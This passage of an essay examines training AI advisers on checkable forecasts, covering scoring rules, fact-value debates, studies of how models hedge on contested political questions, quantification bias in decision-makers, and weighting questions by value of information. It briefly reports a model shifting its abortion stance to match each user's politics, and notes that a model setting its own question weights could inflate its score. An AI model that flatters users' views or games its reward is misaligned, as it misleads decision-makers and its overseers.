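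Governments do not impose sanctions at random, so scoring forecasts "with sanctions" on the governments that imposed them and forecasts "without" on the rest can be misleading, even across many similar cases. In an invented set of 200 border standoffs, sanctions lower the risk of invasion from 40 to 30 per cent in dangerous standoffs and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones.

| Standoffs | Sanctions imposed | Invasions | No sanctions | Invasions |
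|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100) | 80 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| All (200) | 100 | 25 | 100 | 16 |

A forecaster who cannot tell dangerous standoffs from mild ones gets the best score by putting the chance of invasion at 25 per cent with sanctions and 16 per cent without. Both numbers are well calibrated, but together they make it look as if sanctions cause invasions. Training rewards a model for telling the two kinds of standoff apart, but the model can do so only from the news it can read, and governments often act on unpublished intelligence.

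Knowing every fact would not settle the trade-off between hardship and deterrence. Suppose sanctions would cut the risk of invasion from 40 to 15 per cent and eliminate 20,000 export jobs. They are worth imposing for anyone who would give up more than 20,000 ÷ 0.25 = 80,000 jobs to prevent a certain invasion. A minister who would give up 50,000 would therefore oppose the sanctions, and one who would give up 200,000 would support them. If the jobs are gone five years later and the neighbour has not invaded, neither minister has been proved wrong. A forecast of a poll asking voters for their own figure could be checked, but it would be a forecast of opinion. Scoring advisers against other forecasters' judgments would also provide a reward, but not one based on an outcome.

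A framing cannot be true or false because it is not a claim. "How can we deter the neighbour?" and "How can we settle the dispute over the river?" can both be asked about the same troops at the same border. The question about deterrence is more useful if an attack may come this week, and the one about the river is more useful if the foreign ministry is planning for the next decade. A trainer could try to score a framing by results such as whether the troops go home after a treaty. The trainer would then have to know what the troops would have done without the treaty and decide how much the water given up in it was worth, so the difficulties in (c) and (d) apply here too.

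### The case for leaving values to leaders

Whether the missing score matters depends on whether an adviser should answer value questions at all. There is an old and respectable view that it should not. Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber argued that people can learn from an empirical science what they are able to do and what they would have to give up to do it, but not what they ought to do.

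Hanson would build this division into the constitution. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, speculators would bet on which policies raise it, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would help. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for combining people's values and for combining their information. He would replace only the second function, hence his slogan, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". By this standard, an adviser that forecasts very well but offers no view on hardship is working as it should.

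Futarchy needs somebody to write down the welfare measure before the betting starts. Hanson thinks national income might be good enough, and that representatives could improve on it by adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment, each of which would need a weight. If the measure has no term for territory, the market would reject sanctions that protected a poor border province, because losing the province would barely change national income. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he thinks values and beliefs are not so easily separated.

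The political scientist Roger Pielke uses "honest broker" in a more demanding sense than the common one of an adviser who sticks to the facts. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he distinguishes the honest broker from the science arbiter, who answers questions that the methods of science can settle. An honest broker clarifies the range of options, as a travel website shows customers where they could go without choosing the destination. The broker sometimes also expands that range, which can include inventing options nobody had seen. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* points out that where values are in dispute, Pielke leaves scientists the roles of broker and open advocate, both of which involve acknowledging that facts and values mix.

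An adviser that is strong on predictions and reserved on values is therefore a science arbiter. To be an honest broker, it would have to bring up the water treaty, and outcome-scored training does not reward that kind of contribution. Pielke also thinks committees do both jobs better than individuals because no one person sees an issue from every side, an advantage a government gives up if it consults a single model.

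This matters more for some decisions than for others. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. Nearly everyone wants to survive a tornado, so a good forecast almost settles what to do, whereas no forecast settles abortion policy. Decisions about sanctions fall somewhere in between.

### The case that values are already in the facts

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot leave value judgments to others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

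Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with the reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. A vaccine may be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a scientist who simply declares it safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead give both the probability of contamination and let each decide. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he conceded that his view had difficulties that might be fatal, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability.

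Outcome-scored training makes Jeffrey's proposal more practical than it was in 1956. A model can report a 15 per cent probability without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and a proper scoring rule can reward that forecast without a theory of what the probability means. Value judgments still enter in at least two places.

The choice of scoring rule is a value judgment. Suppose a leader acts whenever the forecast f of some danger exceeds a threshold t, because a false alarm causes a loss of t and a missed danger causes a loss of 1 − t. If the danger is real, the leader loses 1 − t whenever t is above f, and the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − f)²/2. If the danger is not real, the average loss is f²/2. These losses are half the Brier score, so training on the Brier score is equivalent to training for a leader whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to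 1. But a head of government who would mobilise at a 5 per cent risk of invasion needs to know whether the risk is 3 or 8 per cent, and hardly cares whether it is 60 or 80. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), so very low and very high thresholds count more.

A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would report them under either scoring rule. But a model of limited ability will tend to be most accurate where the rule puts the most weight, so choosing a rule also means choosing where accuracy matters most.

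Values also affect what the adviser leaves out, since no page of advice can list every probability. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the neighbour will cut off gas in midwinter, leaving it out has the same effect on the reader as saying it is too unlikely to matter, which is the kind of acceptance Rudner described. Whether the risk should be mentioned depends on how bad a winter without gas would be. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2009), quoted in *Inductive Risk*, holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set their burdens of proof to match.

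The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that facts and values can be cleanly separated even within single words, since a word like "cruel" both describes and judges. "Aggression" is another such word. A question-writer who replaces "aggression" with a count of missiles, as the FutureSearch prompt did with "war", is judging which hostile acts matter.

Both sides would let the head of government choose between fuel prices and security. They disagree about whether an adviser can report the facts without already making part of that choice, and the answer depends largely on who picks the questions. If the head of government writes each question and the adviser returns a probability, the choice stays almost entirely with the head of government, apart from the weighting implicit in the scoring rule. If the adviser writes the whole page, Rudner's side has the better argument, because choosing what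 to cover is a judgement about what matters, even if each sentence is neutral. Training on filtered questions adds a further choice, which the people who built the filters made with no particular leader in mind.

### Reserve is not the same as hedging

An adviser can leave the value judgment to the head of government and still be useful. For example, it can say "Impose sanctions if you would give up more than 80,000 jobs to prevent an invasion, and otherwise don't." That answer commits the adviser to estimates of how likely an invasion is with and without sanctions, and of how many jobs sanctions would eliminate. This division of labour doesn't justify answering "There are strong arguments on both sides", which is hedging because it commits the adviser to nothing.

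Developers' own evaluations do not separate balance from unhelpful hedging. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from five political angles, with another model grading each reply for bias on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader penalises replies that dismiss the user's view, inflame it, cover only one side, refuse without good reason, or present a political opinion as the model's own. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower (less biased) than earlier models, and refusals were rare. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show political bias, partly because few conversations are politically slanted. A reply that gives the model's own political opinion loses points on this test, but a balanced list of considerations can avoid a penalty even if it tells the reader nothing useful.

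A model can score well on the tests in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) without ever taking a position. The tests used 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for opposite sides of the same issue. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides alike in 95 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. Opus 4.1 declined to help in 5 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3 per cent.

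Results were very different in a study that measured whether systems commit to a view. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked questions such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. Two language models judged the replies and agreed on 94 per cent of them.

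| System | No view on abortion | No view on pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 27% |

Claude's 92 per cent is far above the refusal rates of 3 and 5 per cent that Anthropic reported for earlier versions. The models and prompts differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Anthropic counted a reply as a refusal only if the model declined to engage.

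An adviser that takes positions is worse than one that hedges if it tells each head of government what they already think. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion, but its position changed with the user's politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude answered 35 per cent of the time when the user was strongly conservative and 3 per cent of the time otherwise.

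Models can also hedge by discussing a related topic instead of the question itself. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test that puts models through several rounds of political role-play, the models were noncommittal on many topics, and their replies often dealt more with how to communicate a position than with the decision itself.

### Where the hedging comes from

As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these systems learned from real outcomes, so their hedging must have other sources. Written rules are an obvious one. Since early 2024 Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit a list of character traits, and the trait covering topics such as abortion and gun control includes the line "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Training on human approval probably encourages hedging too. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors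 in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers. In the same research, more users trusted a more neutral stance. If raters share that preference, a reward based on their ratings will favour neutrality.

Comparisons of models before and after tuning point to the same stage of development. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave models posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked the models whether they supported or opposed each one. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure". The study compared three base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of them tuned to follow instructions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen.

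Some of that rise may be an artefact. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), base models give weak political signals partly because they are bad at following prompts, so a base model's "support" may mean little. Tuning also makes many changes at once, and Osman and colleagues only suggest that developers' efforts at neutrality explain the result. Timoneda argues more generally that developers disclose so little of the process that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

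*The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined one model's internal activity rather than its answers. The researchers used a tool that splits this activity into features and picked out five that seemed to carry political content. These were active on some of 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the tuned version. The labels are imprecise, since one "political" feature also responded to a prompt about a healthy breakfast. The paper nevertheless argues that tuning adds a shallow neutrality and leaves partisan structure underneath. If so, further training of any kind might disturb that neutrality, and outcome-scored training could make a model hedge less.

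Training on outcomes could also make a model hedge more. One forecaster trained only on a probability score learned to answer "Unknown", and that habit might spread to questions about values. But forecasting practice makes a model commit to a number thousands of times, which might have the opposite effect.

Checkability helps separate the possible causes of hedging. If outcome scoring made models hedge because value judgments earn no reward, they should hedge on all value judgments, including harmless ones. But most of the six systems Timoneda tested readily said whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and five firmly condemned Nazism to every user, though neither judgment has an outcome to check. Those five were also firm on climate change. The systems hedged where the public is divided, which fits neutrality rules or training that discouraged displeasing raters.

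To show that outcome scoring causes hedging, researchers would need to start from one model and change only the reward. Tuned models are a poor starting point, as these invented shares of replies that take no view on contested questions illustrate.

| Starting model | Before outcome-scored training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without neutrality training | 10% | 20% |
| With neutrality training | 90% | 92% |

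Outcome scoring doubles the hedging in one row but barely changes it in the other, where the tuned model already hedges nine times in ten and has little room to hedge more. An experiment that used only the tuned model would probably miss the effect. Another copy of the model should get the same amount of training on mathematics problems, because Tu and colleagues found that other checkable rewards also change how readily a model answers.

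The questions should include contested value judgments, harmless ones like the pizza question, and forecasts. If hedging rose only on the contested questions, that would suggest the training had strengthened an existing caution about politics. If it also rose on the harmless ones but not on forecasts, that would point to the missing reward as the cause. The raters would also have to count conditional answers, such as the one with the 80,000 jobs, separately from empty ones, or they would score a good science arbiter as a failure.

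## How decision-makers weigh advice that is partly in numbers

Readers can enlarge the bias even if training leaves the unscored parts of the advice unchanged. Suppose an adviser used to write that parliament would probably pass the sanctions bill and that sanctions would bring hardship at home. After outcome-scored training, it gives the bill a 72 per cent chance of passing and repeats the warning about hardship word for word. The advice has improved, but the head of government now sees one claim with a number and one without, and experiments suggest that people give the number extra weight.

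### The quantification experiments

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments on managerial, policy and consumer choices. Eight are in the main text, with 9,303 participants, and 13 are in the supplement, with 13,936. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers presented one attribute, chosen at random, as a number and the other in words or as a picture. People shifted towards the option that was better on the numerical attribute, an effect the researchers call quantification fixation.

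In one policy experiment, 2,000 participants imagined living in a city where residents vote on part of the public budget. They chose between two plans for a park. One scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other had these scores reversed. Some participants saw the benefit scores as numbers and the efficiency scores as bar graphs, and the rest saw the opposite. For half of each group, the researchers replaced 75 and 25 with awkward fractions of the same value, 51/68 and 23/92. The table shows the share who chose the park with the higher benefit score.

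| Form of the numbers | Benefit as a number | Efficiency as a number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (75/100 and 25/100) | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 points |
| Awkward (51/68 and 23/92) | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 points |

The effect disappeared with the awkward fractions, and even reversed slightly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can compare numbers. It is easy to see that 75 is 50 more than 25, but hard to see at a glance how far 51/68 is from 23/92.

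Other results weaken this explanation a little. *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* reports that when the scores were 90 and 75, awkward fractions reduced the gap from about 34 points to 25 but did not eliminate it. In two more experiments, participants rated how easy and comfortable each kind of information was to use. Controlling for those ratings shrank the gap from 29.5 to 25.6 points in one and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other. Most of the gap remained, either because the ratings are a crude measure of ease or because something else also contributes.

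The effect also disappeared when both attributes took the same form. In an experiment, Chang and colleagues asked another 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance (95 per cent against 80) and the other more likely to stay (90 per cent against 70). The instructions listed the verbal equivalents, such as "almost certain" for 95 per cent, so the words and numbers carried the same information.

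| What participants saw as numbers | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Numbers distorted the choice only when they described one attribute and words described the other. Advice would mix numbers and words in this way if training turned only its checkable parts into probabilities.

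### Two bills on one page

Suppose a head of government can bring one of two bills to parliament, a trade embargo or a set of banking sanctions. The adviser gives the embargo a 72 per cent chance of passing and the sanctions 55 per cent, and adds that the embargo would hurt many households and the sanctions few. If leaders responded as the participants in the promotion experiment did, giving numbers only for the chances of passing would move between 6 and 16 leaders in every hundred towards the embargo, even if what the adviser wrote about hardship stayed the same.

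Some of that shift might be reasonable. A well-calibrated 72 per cent is more informative than "probably", so the forecast deserves more weight than it had before. In the promotion experiment the words and numbers meant the same thing, so the whole shift was a distortion. But "many households" is much vaguer than the phrases in that experiment, so a leader has even less to compare.

The participants were mostly members of the public making quick, hypothetical choices, but the effect persisted when money was at stake. In one experiment, people hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's performance. Those who saw the less useful test score as a number earned 6 per cent less. No participant had to choose how much hardship a country should bear, though, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect may vanish or reverse in moral trade-offs, where people can find it distasteful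 to use numbers.

The adviser could also put hardship into numbers, for example by estimating that the embargo would eliminate 20,000 export jobs. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave out harms the job figure does not measure, such as the strain on a region that depends on a single factory. Another suggestion, reported in Chicago Booth's summary of the research, is that presenters should stress the size of whatever they cannot quantify. Chang and colleagues had not yet tested whether making the unquantified side easier to compare reduces the effect.

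### Forecasts that went unused

Many people who work on forecasting complain that leaders ignore precise forecasts. From 2010 the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it, and these proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked why the agencies made so little use of it. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates cited the market before its funding ended in 2020. No interviewee knew of any attempt to use forecasts like those of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project in a finished report.

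Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, whose jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. Fifteen gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 14 to a lack of interest in probabilities, and 12 to not knowing that the forecasts were accurate. Only two mentioned that the forecasts were hard to use, and two mentioned that they came without clear reasoning.

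People who have tried to introduce forecasting into government often put the complaint more sharply. They describe forecasters who spend weeks defining the terms of a question no minister has asked, while officials want help working out which events to worry about. They also describe ministers' offices that send back percentages as too technical. These people have seen the process from the inside, but their accounts are anecdotes, and some of them sell the training they recommend.

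The interviews are more systematic, but they don't establish why the forecasts went unused. The researchers mainly recruited people with links to forecasting projects, and acknowledge that their sample is probably unrepresentative. Their main question was how to turn new forecasting initiatives into permanent programmes, so they inferred the causes of failure from the remedies people proposed. They sorted the answers into five explanations chosen beforehand, and counted an explanation if any of the three researchers thought it fitted. One of these, "lack of interest", covers both a minister who dislikes percentages and one who finds the question irrelevant. Counting citations also misses analysts who looked at the market without mentioning it.

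The most common explanation, bureaucratic politics, has little to do with which questions the forecasts answered. Analysts who have built careers on their expertise gain nothing by promoting a rival source. The market also had no permanent home. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time, then returned it to the research agency that had helped launch it, whose leaders thought running it permanently was outside their remit.

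*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test the common worry that precise probabilities bias decisions. People given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. When participants estimated the probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. The study offers some reassurance that a figure like 72 per cent would not make a head of government reckless, but it leaves open whether the figure would lead them to give less weight to a sentence about hardship.

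### Foreign aid and what auditors can count

A government's preference for what it can measure may last for years. Natsios (2010), in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, argues that this happened in American foreign aid. Natsios, who had run the US Agency for International Development (USAID), thinks the aid programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform poor countries. An agency can count immunisations much more easily than it can show that it has strengthened a health ministry. He blames auditors, budget offices and congressional committees for demanding quick, countable results.

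His main evidence is how the US allocated its aid budget. Health programmes rose from about 6 per cent of the budget in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance, which he considers among the most important, received 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. He also reports that USAID granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s but fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010, because the programme could not produce outcome figures quickly. He does not make clear whether the earlier figure is for a single year, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

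Natsios also cites a USAID-commissioned study of the agency's democracy and governance programmes between 1985 and 2005. It found that the spending had a positive effect on measures of democracy, and that some of the effect appeared only several years later. An official who judged the programmes while they were running would have missed part of their value, much as a trainer who scores only short-range questions misses the value of a long-range forecast.

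The budget figures are consistent with his argument but do not prove it, and Natsios himself names other causes. Health programmes appeal to the media and to Congress, and no lobby opposes them, whereas governance programmes threaten powerful people in recipient countries. The United States also started a very large programme against HIV/AIDS in 2003. A larger share for health is not necessarily a mistake, since those programmes save lives. His essay is the view of a former head of the agency who thought its auditors had damaged it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, a research brief on aid agencies, makes the milder claim that pressure to meet targets can sometimes make performance worse.

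USAID's officers favoured measurable work because they had to report measurements, so they are more like the teacher with a bonus for test scores than the people choosing a park. Advice could distort policy in the same way. A minister who has to justify a decision to parliament may rely on the 72 per cent figure because it is easy to defend, even if the sentence about hardship was more persuasive.

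### Whether the two effects conflict

Leaders may ignore numbers that seem irrelevant, then give too much weight to the ones they accept as relevant. Both could happen because the evidence for each comes from a different stage of a decision. Chang and colleagues found overweighting in experiments where everyone had to make a choice and was shown numbers that mattered to it. In the intelligence agencies, forecasts were neglected earlier and seldom reached a finished report.

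If this is right, the size of the distortion depends heavily on how many forecasts get past the earlier stage. Suppose seeing a forecast changes 12 decisions in a hundred. If only one briefing in twenty includes the forecast, it changes fewer than one in a hundred. An AI adviser could remove most of that protection, since a head of government who consults it directly gets the number without an analyst or a private office in between. Silent recasting would weaken the protection that remains, because the leader might not notice that the forecast was off the point. Choosing checkable questions that bear more closely on the decision would make the forecasts more useful, but it would also bring more of them past the earlier stage and so could make overweighting more common.

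Differences between people could also explain both effects. In an experiment with 602 adults representative of the US population, Chang and colleagues found an average gap of 30 points between the two versions of a choice between charities. Each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort with numbers widened the gap by about 10 points, while skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Some ministers may therefore skip the percentages while others in the same cabinet rely on them too much. Those who most like using an AI forecaster may well be among the ministers who rely on the percentages too much.

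There is also some evidence that people do not ignore irrelevant numbers. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave weight even to superfluous figures. No published experiment appears to have tested relevance and format together. One could give officials a page on the two sanctions bills that forecasts either each bill's chance of passing or the chance that each vote would take place before noon. Half the officials would see the forecast in numbers and half in words. If leaders ignore irrelevant information, the format should change their choices only when the forecast is about passing. If numerical forecasts of the vote's timing also changed their choices, a leader's sense of relevance would offer little protection against an adviser that makes precise forecasts about the wrong things.

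## Choosing checkable questions that bear on the larger one

Supporters of forecasting attribute many of these problems to the choice of checkable questions, not to checkability itself. A head of government learns almost nothing useful from a forecast of which minister will present the sanctions bill. A forecast of whether a neighbouring country will call up its reservists next month is just as easy to check, and it helps in judging the risk of war.

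In his 2015 class, Tetlock said that some critics compared forecasting tournaments to the drunk's search under the streetlight. He accepted part of the criticism, saying that researchers knew much more about measuring accuracy than about measuring the quality of questions. His own tournaments had not explicitly rewarded anyone for writing good questions.

### Rigour, relevance and question clusters

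Tetlock described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Rigorous questions resolve within a set time and leave no room for argument. Relevant questions bear on what policymakers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions. Anyone can look up Spanish bond yields, but they are weak evidence of whether the eurozone will survive. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which Tetlock wrote with Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov, recommends mixing rigorous questions of doubtful relevance with relevant questions that are hard to resolve.

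It also proposes question clusters, sets of short-range questions that together bear on a larger one. Each question should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other questions. To gauge whether China will become more aggressive, Tetlock suggested asking about clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending. No single answer would settle the matter, but together the answers could shift an informed reader's view.

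The political scientist Margaret Levi, who attended the class, objected that such events might not add up to a more aggressive China, since each could be a brief response to something local. Tetlock agreed, and said that a cluster of them only makes that conclusion more probable. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists how much each answer should change the probability among the unresolved issues.

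One approach is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with probabilities for how each depends on the others. In a trial the post describes, 25 teams used software for building these networks, while 58 people worked alone with ordinary tools. The teams did much better on three probability problems. But the trial did not separate the effect of the software from the effect of teamwork, and the problems resembled logic puzzles more than political forecasts.

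### What an indicator is worth

The value of information measures how much the answer to one question is expected to change the answer to another. Suppose the adviser gives a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour will invade within five years. One measure of the uncertainty in a forecast of probability p is its variance, p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects. Here the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090.

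Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour will call up reservists next month. If it does, the chance of invasion rises to 30 per cent, and if it does not, the chance drops to 5 per cent. The variance would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 after a call-up and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 without one. The expected variance is therefore

0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080.

Learning whether there is a call-up reduces the uncertainty by 0.010 on average, from 0.090, or by about a ninth. A call-up would make the adviser less certain, because 30 per cent is closer to even odds than 10 per cent, but uncertainty has to fall only on average across the two possibilities.

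The table compares this indicator with two others, using invented probabilities.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of invasion if "yes" | Chance of invasion if "no" | Expected variance | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the neighbour call up reservists next month? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.0800 | 0.0100 |
| Will parliament pass the sanctions bill by the end of next month? | 80% | 9.5% | 12% | 0.0899 | 0.0001 |
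| Will the national football team win its next match? | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.0900 | 0 |

All three questions are equally checkable, but the call-up is worth a hundred times as much as the vote, and the football match is worth nothing.

Dramatic events often score poorly because they are unlikely. An event that made invasion certain but had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would be worth about 0.0008, less than a tenth of the value of the call-up. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes the same point about nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction but is extremely unlikely. A naval skirmish that killed a few people is much likelier but would hardly raise the risk. Good indicators are likelier than the attack and would change the risk more than the skirmish.

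By the same arithmetic, the questions in a cluster should not overlap. Suppose a second indicator, such as the arrival of field hospitals at the border, is as informative as the call-up. If the two always occur together, the pair is still worth 0.010, but if their errors are unrelated, it is worth about 0.021, and the chance of invasion rises to 62 per cent when both occur.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

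McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for such indicators for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, then described an event that was at least 10 per cent likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewer then asked for a later event that would raise it further, and so on. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events with a revised estimate on each branch.

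The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 resolvable questions. One interviewee worried that AI systems might lock many people out of some important part of public administration. In the resolvable version, the answer is "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or meet one of several similar thresholds.

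Eight superforecasters rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers shortened the list using these ratings and others from colleagues who stood in for the experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. McCaslin and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is related to the logarithmic score, instead of variance. They reported the share of each person's uncertainty that a question would be expected to remove. By this measure, the question about the call-up of reservists would remove about 14 per cent.

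The researchers compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths by 2050 and the world's response does little | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, money, housing or travel by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
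| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a long-standing bet on the Turing test before 2030 | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every question from the sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

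The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. McCaslin and colleagues chose the sites' questions by popularity and acknowledge that the sites were not trying to find informative ones. Most of the 13 interview questions had also passed a screening, done partly by the same superforecasters who later rated them.

A single person can also dominate the averages. For the question about AI shutting people out, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. These estimates imply that answering the question would remove about 25 per cent of that person's uncertainty. Without this response, the average reduction in uncertainty would fall from 3.55 to about 0.5 per cent.

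How informative a question appears also depends on whom the researchers ask. They surveyed 11 experts worried about AI, four to six of whom answered each question. On average, these experts expected that learning whether an aligned, human-level AI would exist by 2070 would reduce their uncertainty by 14.7 per cent, while the superforecasters expected a reduction of 0.37 per cent. Any weight given to a question based on such answers relies on judgements that have not been scored. Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether people change their minds as they predicted, but not whether they were right to.

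Tetlock has suggested letting rival camps write the questions. Supporters and opponents of a policy would each submit ten or twenty questions they expected to answer better than the other side. A camp would win if it also did better on its opponents' questions. He doubted that prominent commentators would join, because their admirers already expect them to win.

Conditional trees also take a lot of work. The method needed more than 20 interviews, a team of question-writers and long surveys, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them.

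### Putting the weights into a reward

Trainers could multiply the reward for each forecast by its question's value of information. An honest forecast would still earn the highest expected reward, because multiplying a proper score by a fixed positive number does not change which forecast is best. But a mistake about the call-up would reduce the reward a hundred times as much as an equally large mistake about the vote.

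Multiplying rewards by a weight for each question would not work with an algorithm that divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers to the same question, because every answer in the group has the same weight and the division cancels it. Trainers could instead use the weights to decide how often each question appears in training.

The weights would matter more if the adviser chose its own claims. In the earlier example, an honest prediction scored 0.90 on average when the claim was that the foreign ministry would condemn the sanctions, but only 0.16 when the claim was that the neighbour would cut gas exports first. If the condemnation has a weight of 0.0001 and the gas cut 0.010, their weighted scores are 0.00009 and 0.0016, so the more useful claim scores nearly 18 times as high. Someone other than the model would have to set the weights, since a model that set its own could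 raise its score by giving its safest claims large weights.

For some questions, prediction markets could supply the weights instead of experts. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, score a question by how far the market's estimate of a larger outcome moves when the smaller question resolves. Suppose a market puts the chance of invasion at 10 per cent. If it moves to 30 per cent after a call-up and to 5 per cent without one, the average squared movement is

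0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010,

the same as the value of information calculated above. In any one case researchers see only one of the two movements, but over many questions the average comes out right. Dai and colleagues use an entropy-based version of this calculation.

The method works only where a busy market exists for the larger question, and it assumes that the market's prices are good estimates. It also counts price movements caused by other news on the same day. If traders guess the answer a week early, the price hardly moves when the question resolves, and the question looks uninformative.

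*CruxBench* tests models rather than training them. Its review of earlier work on forecasting models, including models trained on resolved events, finds that researchers mainly evaluated accuracy, not the ability to pick informative signals. The rewards used by Turtel, Chandak and Ye, each with colleagues, also do not depend on how much a question bears on a larger one. It is unclear whether any developer has trained a model with rewards weighted by that measure.

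### Language models as question-writers

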